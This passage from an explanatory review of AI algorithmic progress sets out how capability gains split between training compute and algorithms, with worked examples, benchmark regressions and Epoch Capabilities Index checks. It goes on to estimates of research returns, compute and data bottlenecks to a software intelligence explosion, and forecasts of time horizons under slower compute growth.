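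This makes it risky to use a historical rate in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster measures efficiency growth of 63% a year against LSTMs, then predicts the same rate for a developer whose compute stays constant. On the paper's assumptions, the developer would get none of that growth, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing.

Forethought estimates the size of this error with figures from the earlier version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew along its historical path, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Even the slower rate overstates ongoing progress, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs, which developers can do only once. The later improvements in the current version, 1.33-fold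 from components and twofold from mixture of experts, multiply to about 2.7-fold over the six years to 2023. That is 18% a year, not far from the 24% a year that Patel and Han found for recipes, though neither figure includes gains from better data.

A forecaster can also count the same gain twice. In the invented example at the start of this section, the new method adds 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster can describe this as a slope of 12 with a constant method, or as the old slope of 10 with an efficiency gain that keeps growing. Using the new slope and the growing gain together would predict 14.4 points instead of 12. Such double counting could easily happen in practice, because estimates of k come from recent Transformers, while some estimates of A go back to older designs.

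The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain the fast progress measured since 2023, because nearly all the models compared, old and new, are Transformers and already have the steeper slope. Gains that grow with scale from mixture of experts or RL could still contribute, as could better data and distillation.

Forethought points out that larger training runs may make new methods worthwhile that give no benefit today, so slow past progress at constant compute does not prove that progress would be slow at a larger constant scale.

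When a gain appears only with scale, there is no single way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. In the invented example, a developer who moves from the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP to the new method at 10²⁵ gains 70 points. If the method changes first, it adds 10 points and compute adds 60. If compute grows first, it adds 50 points and the method adds 20. The two splits differ by 10 points because those points require both the new method and the extra compute.

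## Splitting capability growth between compute and algorithms

If capability depends only on effective compute, dividing its growth between compute and algorithms takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose training compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a. In the equation capability = k ln C + k ln A, compute then adds k ln c a year and algorithms add k ln a. The fraction of the gain that comes from algorithms, called their contribution share, is

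algorithms' share = ln a ÷ (ln a + ln c)

and compute's share is the rest. The slope k cancels, so the share doesn't depend on the units of capability. (It returns as soon as someone has to estimate a from capability scores.)

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, algorithms supply 2.30 ÷ (2.30 + 1.39), or 62% of the growth. If efficiency grows only threefold, they supply 44%. The two shares are equal when a equals c, so whether compute or algorithms dominate comes down to which of them grows faster. Published estimates of a fall on both sides of the line:

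| Yearly growth in efficiency | Algorithms' share, compute growing 4-fold | Compute growing 5-fold | Compute growing 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% | 30% | 63% |
| 3-fold | 44% | 41% | 73% |
| 6-fold | 56% | 53% | 82% |
| 10-fold | 62% | 59% | 85% |
| 50-fold | 74% | 71% | 91% |

The last column matters because the best models have sometimes improved with little growth in training compute.

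### Why the order of counting can matter

The formula fails when the gain from a better method grows with scale, because the split then depends on which change we count first. Here is another invented example:

| | Low compute | High compute | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| New method | 54 | 68 | 14 |
| Gain from method | 4 | 8 | |

A developer who moves from the old method with low compute to the new method with high compute gains 18 points. If we count compute first, compute accounts for 10 points and the method for 8. If we count the method first, the method accounts for 4 points and compute for 14. Compute's share is therefore 56% or 78%, because 4 of the points go to whichever factor we count second.

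Both orders are legitimate, but they measure different things. The extra compute would have added 10 points if methods had not changed. The developer would have ended up 14 points lower without the extra compute and 8 points lower without the new method. Those losses add up to 22 points, more than the whole 18-point gain, so one person can truthfully credit compute with 78% of the progress while another credits methods with 44%.

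The usual compromise is to average over both orders, which gives compute 12 points and the method 6. In game theory this average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The shares always add up to the total, and factors that contribute equally get equal shares. But splitting the disputed points equally is a convention, and no experiment could show that it is the right split.

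On some scales, the split also depends on which factor we count first. Suppose more compute and a better method each multiply the odds of a correct answer by four. Starting from 50%, the first change raises the score to 80% and the second raises it to 94%, so we credit 30 points to whichever factor we count first and 14 to the other. In log-odds, each factor adds the same amount in either order.

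### Compute's share in 809 language models

For this reason, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the regression study of MMLU-Pro scores by Mertens and colleagues, divides gains in log-odds. "Secret sauce" means private techniques that give a developer a lasting advantage. Most of the 809 models are open-weight and come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't count the compute those models use while answering.

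They used the regression to compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, and attributed whatever the regression didn't explain to the individual model. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. They made the same comparison for the smallest models from major developers that could score 15%, starting with Google's Flan-UL2 and ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

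| Change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

At the frontier, compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so compute contributed 2.9. That is about three-quarters of the 3.9 total from the three positive parts, while shared progress contributed less than a fifth. Compute's contribution exceeds the entire net gain because GPT-4.5 performed worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its date and compute.

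The paper's headline figure is higher, saying that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from dividing up a single top model's score, and compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. A share of a score depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary here, so three-quarters is the better figure for growth.

The paper also breaks down the differences in scores among all 809 models, rather than growth. Compute explains 32% of the variation, the developer 14%, and factors specific to individual models 47%. Shared progress explains only 3–10%, depending on the sample. Its share is small because it lifts all models of the same date equally, while models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

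For small models the result is reversed. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, so compute's contribution is negative, and shared progress and developers' own techniques made up for it in roughly equal parts. But Nvidia made Minitron by trimming a model with 15 billion parameters and then distilling it. Minitron's compute figure does not include the training of that larger model, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 did.

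### How firm is three-quarters?

The figure for the frontier depends on the compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai and warned that such figures are very uncertain. This estimate is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and GPT-4.5 slightly less. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.2 and its share from 74% to 69%.

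The slope, which is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute, matters more. It was 0.47 instead of 0.79 when Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the larger half of the major developers' models. With that group's estimates, compute accounts for 54% of the positive gains for the same two models, or 47% with the lower compute figure for GPT-4.5. Shared progress then amounts to about 11-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. These estimates are less precise because the group has only 61 models, but they are more relevant to a claim about the frontier.

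The paper also repeats the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute then contributes +1.5 and shared progress +0.7, while the other two parts are negative. Two problems weaken this apparent confirmation. First, the four parts add up to 1.2, while the scores imply a gain of 1.8. Second, the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, appears to count all 671 billion of its parameters, although each token passes through only 37 billion of them. Counting only those gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reduces compute's contribution to about 0.5, less than that of shared progress.

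The large share for compute comes partly from ending the comparison at GPT-4.5, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. The share for methods is much larger when the comparison ends at a more efficient model.

We also can't tell from the study how much the order of counting matters. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time and found values of 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80 in three successive periods. A rising slope would mean that newer methods get more out of each increase in compute, as in the invented example, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

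### Time saved by professionals

Outcomes other than benchmarks can also be divided this way. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied how quickly people work with AI. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report, and the tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned double pay if experienced colleagues in the same field judged their work to be good.

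The split between compute and algorithms comes from two separate regressions:

1. Time per task falls by 0.083 a year in natural logs, or about 8%, with the release date of the model.
2. Time per task falls by 0.061 for each tenfold increase in the model's training compute. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year among these models, or 0.79 orders of magnitude, which makes 0.048 a year.
3. The remaining 0.035 counts as algorithmic progress.

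By these numbers, compute accounts for 58% of the gain and algorithms for 42%. The paper's discussion section gives that split, but its abstract gives 56% and 44%.

The two-point difference hardly matters, because the effect of compute is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). A rough 95% interval for compute's share, derived from that p-value, runs from well below zero to well above 100%. The second regression also leaves out the release date, so if newer models in the experiment had both more compute and better methods, its estimate of compute's effect includes some of the benefit of those methods. The residual has the opposite problem, since it includes anything else that changed with the date.

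An earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), found a much larger effect. In its experiment, 300 professional translators worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute had helped the consultants, analysts and managers that much, it would account for more than their entire yearly saving in time.

The split also depends on which outcome is measured. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute. When people did the same tasks with the models' help, the grade stayed near 4.35 whichever model they used, so there was no gain in quality to split between compute and algorithms. Merali found that people even made the best models' work worse.

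### A check with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers newer models than either study, including reasoning models. If we know how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds when methods are held constant, we can work out how much of the 14-point yearly rise that Epoch AI reports comes from algorithms.

Meta's Llama families again give an idea of the first number:

- Llama 2 70B took ten times the training compute of Llama 2 7B and scores 15 points more.
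- The largest model of the original LLaMA family took about 13 times the compute of the smallest and scores 14 points more, which is 12 points per tenfold increase.
- Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times the compute of Llama 3.1 8B and scores 14 points more, or 8 points per tenfold increase.

The average slope Ho and colleagues estimated from the same families converts to about 9 points, and the slope Cunningham and colleagues use converts to 15.

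At 12 points per tenfold increase, a rise of 14 points takes 14 ÷ 12, or 1.17 orders of magnitude, so effective compute must grow about 15-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, efficiency must grow about threefold, and algorithms supply 40% of the gain. The table repeats this for the other slopes, and for training compute that grows only 1.5-fold:

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Efficiency growth, compute growing 5-fold | Algorithms' share | Efficiency growth, compute growing 1.5-fold | Algorithms' share |
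|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.7-fold | 25% | 5.7-fold | 81% |
| 12 | 2.9-fold | 40% | 9.8-fold | 85% |
| 9 | 7.2-fold | 55% | 24-fold | 89% |
| 8 | 11-fold | 60% | 37-fold | 90% |

Epoch AI reports a long-run trend of fivefold yearly growth in training compute for the models that use the most of it. But those models don't always set capability records. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, which is less than 1.6-fold growth a year. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them. The split between compute and algorithms at the frontier should be calculated from the compute growth of the record-setting models, so the right-hand columns are probably more accurate up to that date. Epoch AI expected compute to start growing faster again, which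 would bring later progress closer to the left-hand columns.

The older part of the index supports the slower figure. Before reasoning models took over, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the frontier rose only 6 points a year. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, fivefold yearly growth should have added 8 points a year even without algorithmic progress. Either compute grew more slowly among the record-setting models, or a tenfold increase adds fewer than 12 points. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, efficiency must have grown between 1.7-fold and 3.7-fold a year to produce the 6-point rise, depending on the slope. That range includes the rates from the two regressions on language models, 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold.

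The check can't be much more precise than this, because the slope may not be constant. Within Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, but going from 70 to 405 billion added fewer than 5. If the slope at the frontier were that low, a rise of 14 points a year with fivefold growth in compute would mean that efficiency grew more than 200-fold a year. That isn't believable, and the apparent flattening may be noise, since the error margins of the two larger models overlap. But nobody outside the leading companies can measure the slope at the frontier.

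### Progress at constant training compute

The slope matters less when two models used similar amounts of training compute, because compute can then explain little of the gain. OpenAI's o3 came out 25 months after GPT-4 and scores 147 on the index, 21 points higher, but it used less than three times as much training compute. At the slopes above, a threefold increase adds only 4 to 7 points, so training compute accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

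Grok 4 reached the same score, 147, with about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. That much extra compute would add 21 points at a rate of 15 points per tenfold increase, or 11 points at a rate of 8. Compute could therefore explain anything from just over half of Grok 4's improvement over GPT-4 to all of it. Two companies reached the same level of capability within three months of each other with very different mixtures of compute and methods, so no single figure describes compute's share of progress to that level.

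GPT-5 is an even clearer case than o3. It scores 12 points more than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less training compute. If so, compute's share of the gain is negative. Better post-training probably explains the improvement. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that spends $2 million on the new kind of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training to match a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. This cuts the total cost of training about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million.

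These cases show that training compute can't have been the main cause of some of the largest recent gains. Better training methods don't necessarily account for all the rest, because o3 and GPT-5 also use much more compute than GPT-4 did when they answer, and took more compute to develop. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments and final training runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. If "compute" includes experiments and inference, its share of the progress is larger.

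A similar method uses many models at once. Ho and colleagues grouped models into 19 narrow bands of training compute, each spanning a factor of two, and measured how fast the best score in each band rose. Dividing that rate by the total rise at the frontier, 0.55 units a year on their scale, gives the share of progress that needed no extra training compute. These are the results, along with those of their other two methods:

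| Method | Rise at constant compute, units a year | Share of the frontier's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from the Llama families | 0.30 | 54% |
| Regression on compute and date | 0.37 | 67% |
| Bands of compute, median | 0.4 | 73% |

The rates for individual bands range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, and some bands contain only three models. The figure from the bands probably overstates frontier progress, because later models' gains include catch-up progress. The first estimate is more conservative, but its uncertainty range is also wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18% to 91% of the frontier's rise.

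### Experiments that would settle the split

Combining the old and new methods with the old and new amounts of compute gives four possible scores, but the historical record contains only two: the old method with the old compute, and the new method with the new compute. We need at least one of the other two to split the gain between compute and algorithms, and both to find out whether the split depends on which change comes first. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example, since we can't tell from existing models how good it would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its time.

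The most informative experiment would be to train a model with GPT-4's methods and data sources but Grok 4's compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the model should score about 147, the same as Grok 4, which would mean that two years of research added nothing to the score beyond what compute could add. If it adds 8 points, the model should score about 137. The index could distinguish these scores, even though its error margins are often several points wide.

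Few companies would pay around $500 million for such a test. The experimenter would also have to decide whether "old methods" means the old dataset itself or the old way of selecting text, applied to much more of the web. OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset in Patel and Han's experiment, has about 9 billion tokens, while a well-balanced run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs more than 10 trillion, so the model would have to reread the dataset more than a thousand times. Using the old dataset would therefore make old methods look very bad at scale, and much of the gain would then be attributed to data.

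Training with new methods at an old scale is far cheaper, and existing models give a rough idea of the result. Meta's LLaMA-33B took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in early 2023 and scores 107 on the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same amount in 2025 and scores 137. This 30-point gain at constant compute is larger than the frontier's 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 over almost the same time. If this comparison is taken literally, algorithms would account for more than 100% of progress. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model from a company with much stronger models to learn from, and its training compute doesn't reflect either advantage.

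A fair experiment would therefore need stricter rules than a comparison of released models:

- The new recipe may not use a stronger model as a teacher or as a source of synthetic data, or else the teacher's compute counts too.
- The count of compute includes post-training.
- Both models get the same amount of inference compute on each question.
- The experimenter tunes both recipes equally well at every scale, because a badly tuned baseline can make an ordinary method look like a breakthrough, as Wen and colleagues found with optimizers.

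The most practical design is probably to train both recipes at a series of compute budgets, each several times larger than the last, up to perhaps a hundredth of a frontier run. This would show whether the two lines are parallel. If they are, the simple formula for the share holds. If the new recipe's line is steeper, the distance between the lines at each budget gives both possible splits. Reaching frontier scale would still require extrapolating about a hundredfold, but the study of LSTMs and Transformers had to extrapolate about 65,000-fold to reach 2023 training budgets. Epoch AI also suggests undoing individual improvements at larger scales than researchers have tried, and measuring the effects of data and post-training in the same way.

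## What sustains algorithmic progress, and what happens if compute growth slows

Algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute, so even an exact split of progress between compute and algorithms would not show what happens when compute grows more slowly. There are three main accounts of why A, the efficiency term in the equation for effective compute, keeps rising.

On the simplest account, efficiency improves with time:

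A = A₀ × aᵗ

Here A₀ is today's efficiency, a is the yearly factor and t is the number of years from now. Trend models such as the one in the 2024 language study use this formula. Time alone doesn't improve an algorithm, so they implicitly assume that the real causes of progress will continue as before.

Another account is that research produces the gains:

A = A₀ × (S/S₀)^r

S is the cumulative research effort from researchers and their experiments, and S₀ is its value today. The exponent r is the returns to research, so doubling S multiplies efficiency by 2^r. On this account, efficiency has grown steadily because companies kept hiring researchers and running more experiments.

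The remaining account is that scaling up training releases most of the gains:

A = A₀ × (C/C₀)^s

C is training compute, C₀ is its value today, and s measures how strongly the gains depend on scale. For the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the fitted curves imply an s of about 0.39. If efficiency gains come only through this dependence on scale, efficiency stops rising when training compute stops growing, however many good ideas researchers have.

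Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the level of algorithms and C is compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches C. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do.

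### Returns to research

The value r = 1 becomes important once AI does the research. Suppose AI systems have replaced human researchers and run on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of S makes the workforce 2^r times as large. But each doubling of S also takes twice as much work as the one before. It therefore takes 2/2^r times as long:

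| r | First doubling of S | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When r is 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that, on paper, infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. A software intelligence explosion is self-accelerating progress of this kind, with no increase in chips. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. (Strictly, the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently models run, which may not improve at the same rate as training.)

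If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, both in natural logs. Tadepalli uses 0.92 for efficiency, the average rate described earlier, and 0.86 for effort, which corresponds to staff at leading laboratories growing about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an r of 1.07.

Several other estimates exist. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson then modelled the feedback with Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* covers several kinds of software, including computer chess, and notes that detailed records of software progress are rare.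 Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, discuss both language models and computer vision. Tadepalli's comparison of published figures supplies most of this table:

| Source | Evidence | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
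| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so it's unclear from these estimates whether automated research would accelerate. The estimates also depend heavily on what counts as research effort. When Ho and Whitfill counted OpenAI's experiments as well as its staff, giving compute a weight of about two-thirds, effort grew 3.2-fold a year and r was only about 0.95.

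In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires r to be above 1 and AI to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough that the work left to humans doesn't become a bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

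Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. With r at 1 and their k of 6.5 index points, AI would have to make research about 15% more productive for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have reported becoming four times as productive with AI, though Cunningham and colleagues consider that an overestimate.

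But that conclusion depends on the assumption that efficiency grows threefold a year. If it grew tenfold instead, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain somewhat below 9% would be enough.

### Why the measured rate matters in both directions

Anson Ho argues in his newsletter post for Epoch AI that estimates of r based on threefold yearly progress are too low if the true rate is tenfold. The correction would roughly double r, not raise it several-fold as he expects, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly rate, and ln 10 is only 2.1 times ln 3. If the tenfold rate dates only from the rise of post-training, dividing it by long-run growth in research effort overstates r.

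Gains that really came from scaling have the opposite effect, because the usual calculation credits research with all growth in efficiency. If larger training runs were responsible for half of that growth, on a log scale, the true r is half the estimate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast at constant training compute, and acknowledges that this could very plausibly block an explosion. Tadepalli's estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.5. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and effort 2.4-fold, r would fall from 2.7 to 1.3 and stay above the threshold.

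Ho finds an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into these questions. He gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Redwood Research's essay on effective compute gives a median forecast of about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. The gap between these forecasts suggests that the evidence does little to constrain them.

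### Would experiments hold back automated research?

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that research needs only labour. In practice, researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without more chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the economists' version of this objection. It uses a standard formula for combining two inputs, which with equal weights is

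pace of research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to (½)^(1/ρ) times today's. The limit is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2, which Davidson rounds to about 30, and twice today's pace at ρ = −1.

Epoch AI argued that a software-driven acceleration could last only until compute became the bottleneck, but conceded that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly research depends on both inputs. Davidson thinks ρ is probably above −0.2. That would put the ceiling above 30-fold, which would allow an enormous acceleration before compute became the bottleneck.

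The past decade is evidence against a strongly negative ρ. Compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers. If the two were poor substitutes, extra compute should by now be nearly worthless without more researchers, yet companies still compete fiercely for both. Those who think compute is a bottleneck can reply that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Frontier runs have grown along with compute budgets, so a company may be able to run no more of these experiments than it could ten years ago.

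In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both versions. They estimated how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies shift strongly towards an input as it gets cheaper, it must be a good substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means the inputs replace each other well.

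For raw compute, the elasticity came to 2.58. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of near-frontier size instead, it came to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that labour can't replace experiments at all. The result changes what an explosion requires:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the threshold stays at r = 1.
- If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts. With a weight of about two-thirds on compute, the effective returns are a third of r, so Ho and Whitfill's 0.95 becomes about 0.3.
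- If it is below 1, AI labour can't start an explosion. Progress would accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. They cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, which is nine times the compute used for final training runs, not a third. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. AI might also ease the bottleneck by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

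A METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues gives some direct evidence of what extra AI labour achieves today. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and better agents may do better, but it suggests that current AI agents can run out of ideas while they still have compute available.

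### Would data hold it back?

Forethought considers three kinds of data shortage. Developers might need more data of a familiar kind (quantity), better demonstrations of skills the data already include (quality) or examples of skills missing from the data altogether (coverage).

The essay's author worries least about the quantity of data. Software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

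The quality of training data is harder to keep improving. Developers now raise it mainly by drawing on human knowledge. They filter web text, pay experts for step-by-step solutions, and build RL tasks from human-written software. These methods work less well once a model is better than the best humans. AI must then create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time, which takes compute.

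Forethought calls the coverage problem a paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the Transformer because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a successor, no such literature will exist. Models still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so they would be worse at research on the new design than on the old one. Developers could generate training material for each invention, but that takes time and compute.

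Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. If each doubling of S took 50% longer, the doublings in the earlier example with r = 1.5 would take 18, 13 and 9 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6, and would still get shorter. The author would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

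The conclusion depends on that handicap staying constant. If data become harder to improve as AI moves further beyond human ability, the delay grows with every step, which is the same as a lower r. The essay gives no measurements that would rule this out. It does say that data shortages might significantly delay the initial automation of AI research.

Data could also make an explosion more likely. Ho points out that if better data drive most software progress, AI might keep improving by building better RL tasks, without needing larger training runs.

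### Forecasts of time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if experiments were the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model:

1. METR's time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C.
2. In the long run, efficiency grows r times as fast as compute for experiments.
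3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, so both grow at the same rate.

Together these give

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. When they added human researchers to the model, the fall was about 45% instead of 50%.

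Results from models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families give an estimate of 0.454 for e, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Dividing the horizon's growth rate by 0.454 gives the growth rate of effective compute. Subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves efficiency growth of 1.27 a year in natural logs, or 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

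Their forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If success means completing such tasks 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The one-week horizon would arrive about two years late, or seven years late if returns to compute diminish as some of their data suggest.

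The historical record can't confirm that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. Both rates were roughly constant from 2018 to 2025, so their ratio would have looked constant whatever the cause. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expect limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but think that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

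More recent data fit the model somewhat less well. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Strict proportionality would require compute to have grown about one and a half times as fast in the later period. METR's study of Anthropic also found faster improvement in 2026 and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rapid growth in compute for experiments could explain these findings within the model, but research help from AI systems, which the model leaves out, seems a likelier explanation.

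### Three years without growth in compute

Suppose that compute of every kind stops growing today, after a period in which efficiency rose tenfold and training compute fivefold a year. The accounts give very different forecasts for efficiency:

| Account | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Research, constant staff | 4.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 20-fold |
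| Research, staff growing 2.3-fold a year | 5.4-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 41-fold |
| Research by AI, limited by experiments | 7.0-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 99-fold |
| Scaling | None | None | None | None |

If efficiency simply improves with time, effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of 50-fold. Capability then rises indefinitely at about 59% of its former pace (ln 10 ÷ ln 50).

The forecasts from research use Ho and Whitfill's figures for research effort, whose natural log grew by 1.15 a year. Tenfold yearly progress then implies an r of 2.30 ÷ 1.15, or 2. When effort has been growing at that rate, one more year at the current level adds 1.15 times S, the total effort accumulated so far. If staff numbers then stay constant, S reaches 2.15, 3.3 and 4.45 times its starting value after one, two and three years. Because r is 2, efficiency rises by the square of each. Progress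 slows gradually because each year's constant effort is a smaller share of the accumulated total. Whitfill and colleagues' formula leaves out this gradual slowing and would put the growth of time horizons at zero as soon as compute stopped growing.

If AI takes over the research just as compute stops growing, the outcome depends on how far AI labour can replace experiments, which is the question disputed earlier. With the two-thirds weight that the table gives experiments, progress still slows. If AI labour could fully replace the missing experiments, the same formula would reach infinity in about ten months, so some limit outside the model would have to apply.

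The scaling account allows no further gains if compute stops growing, but tenfold yearly progress is hard to explain by scaling alone. With compute growing fivefold a year, s would have to be 1.43, nearly four times the value for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A mix of gains from scaling and gains that come with time is more plausible. If scaling accounted for half of the past gains on a log scale and the rest continued, efficiency would still grow 3.2-fold a year, or 32-fold over three years.

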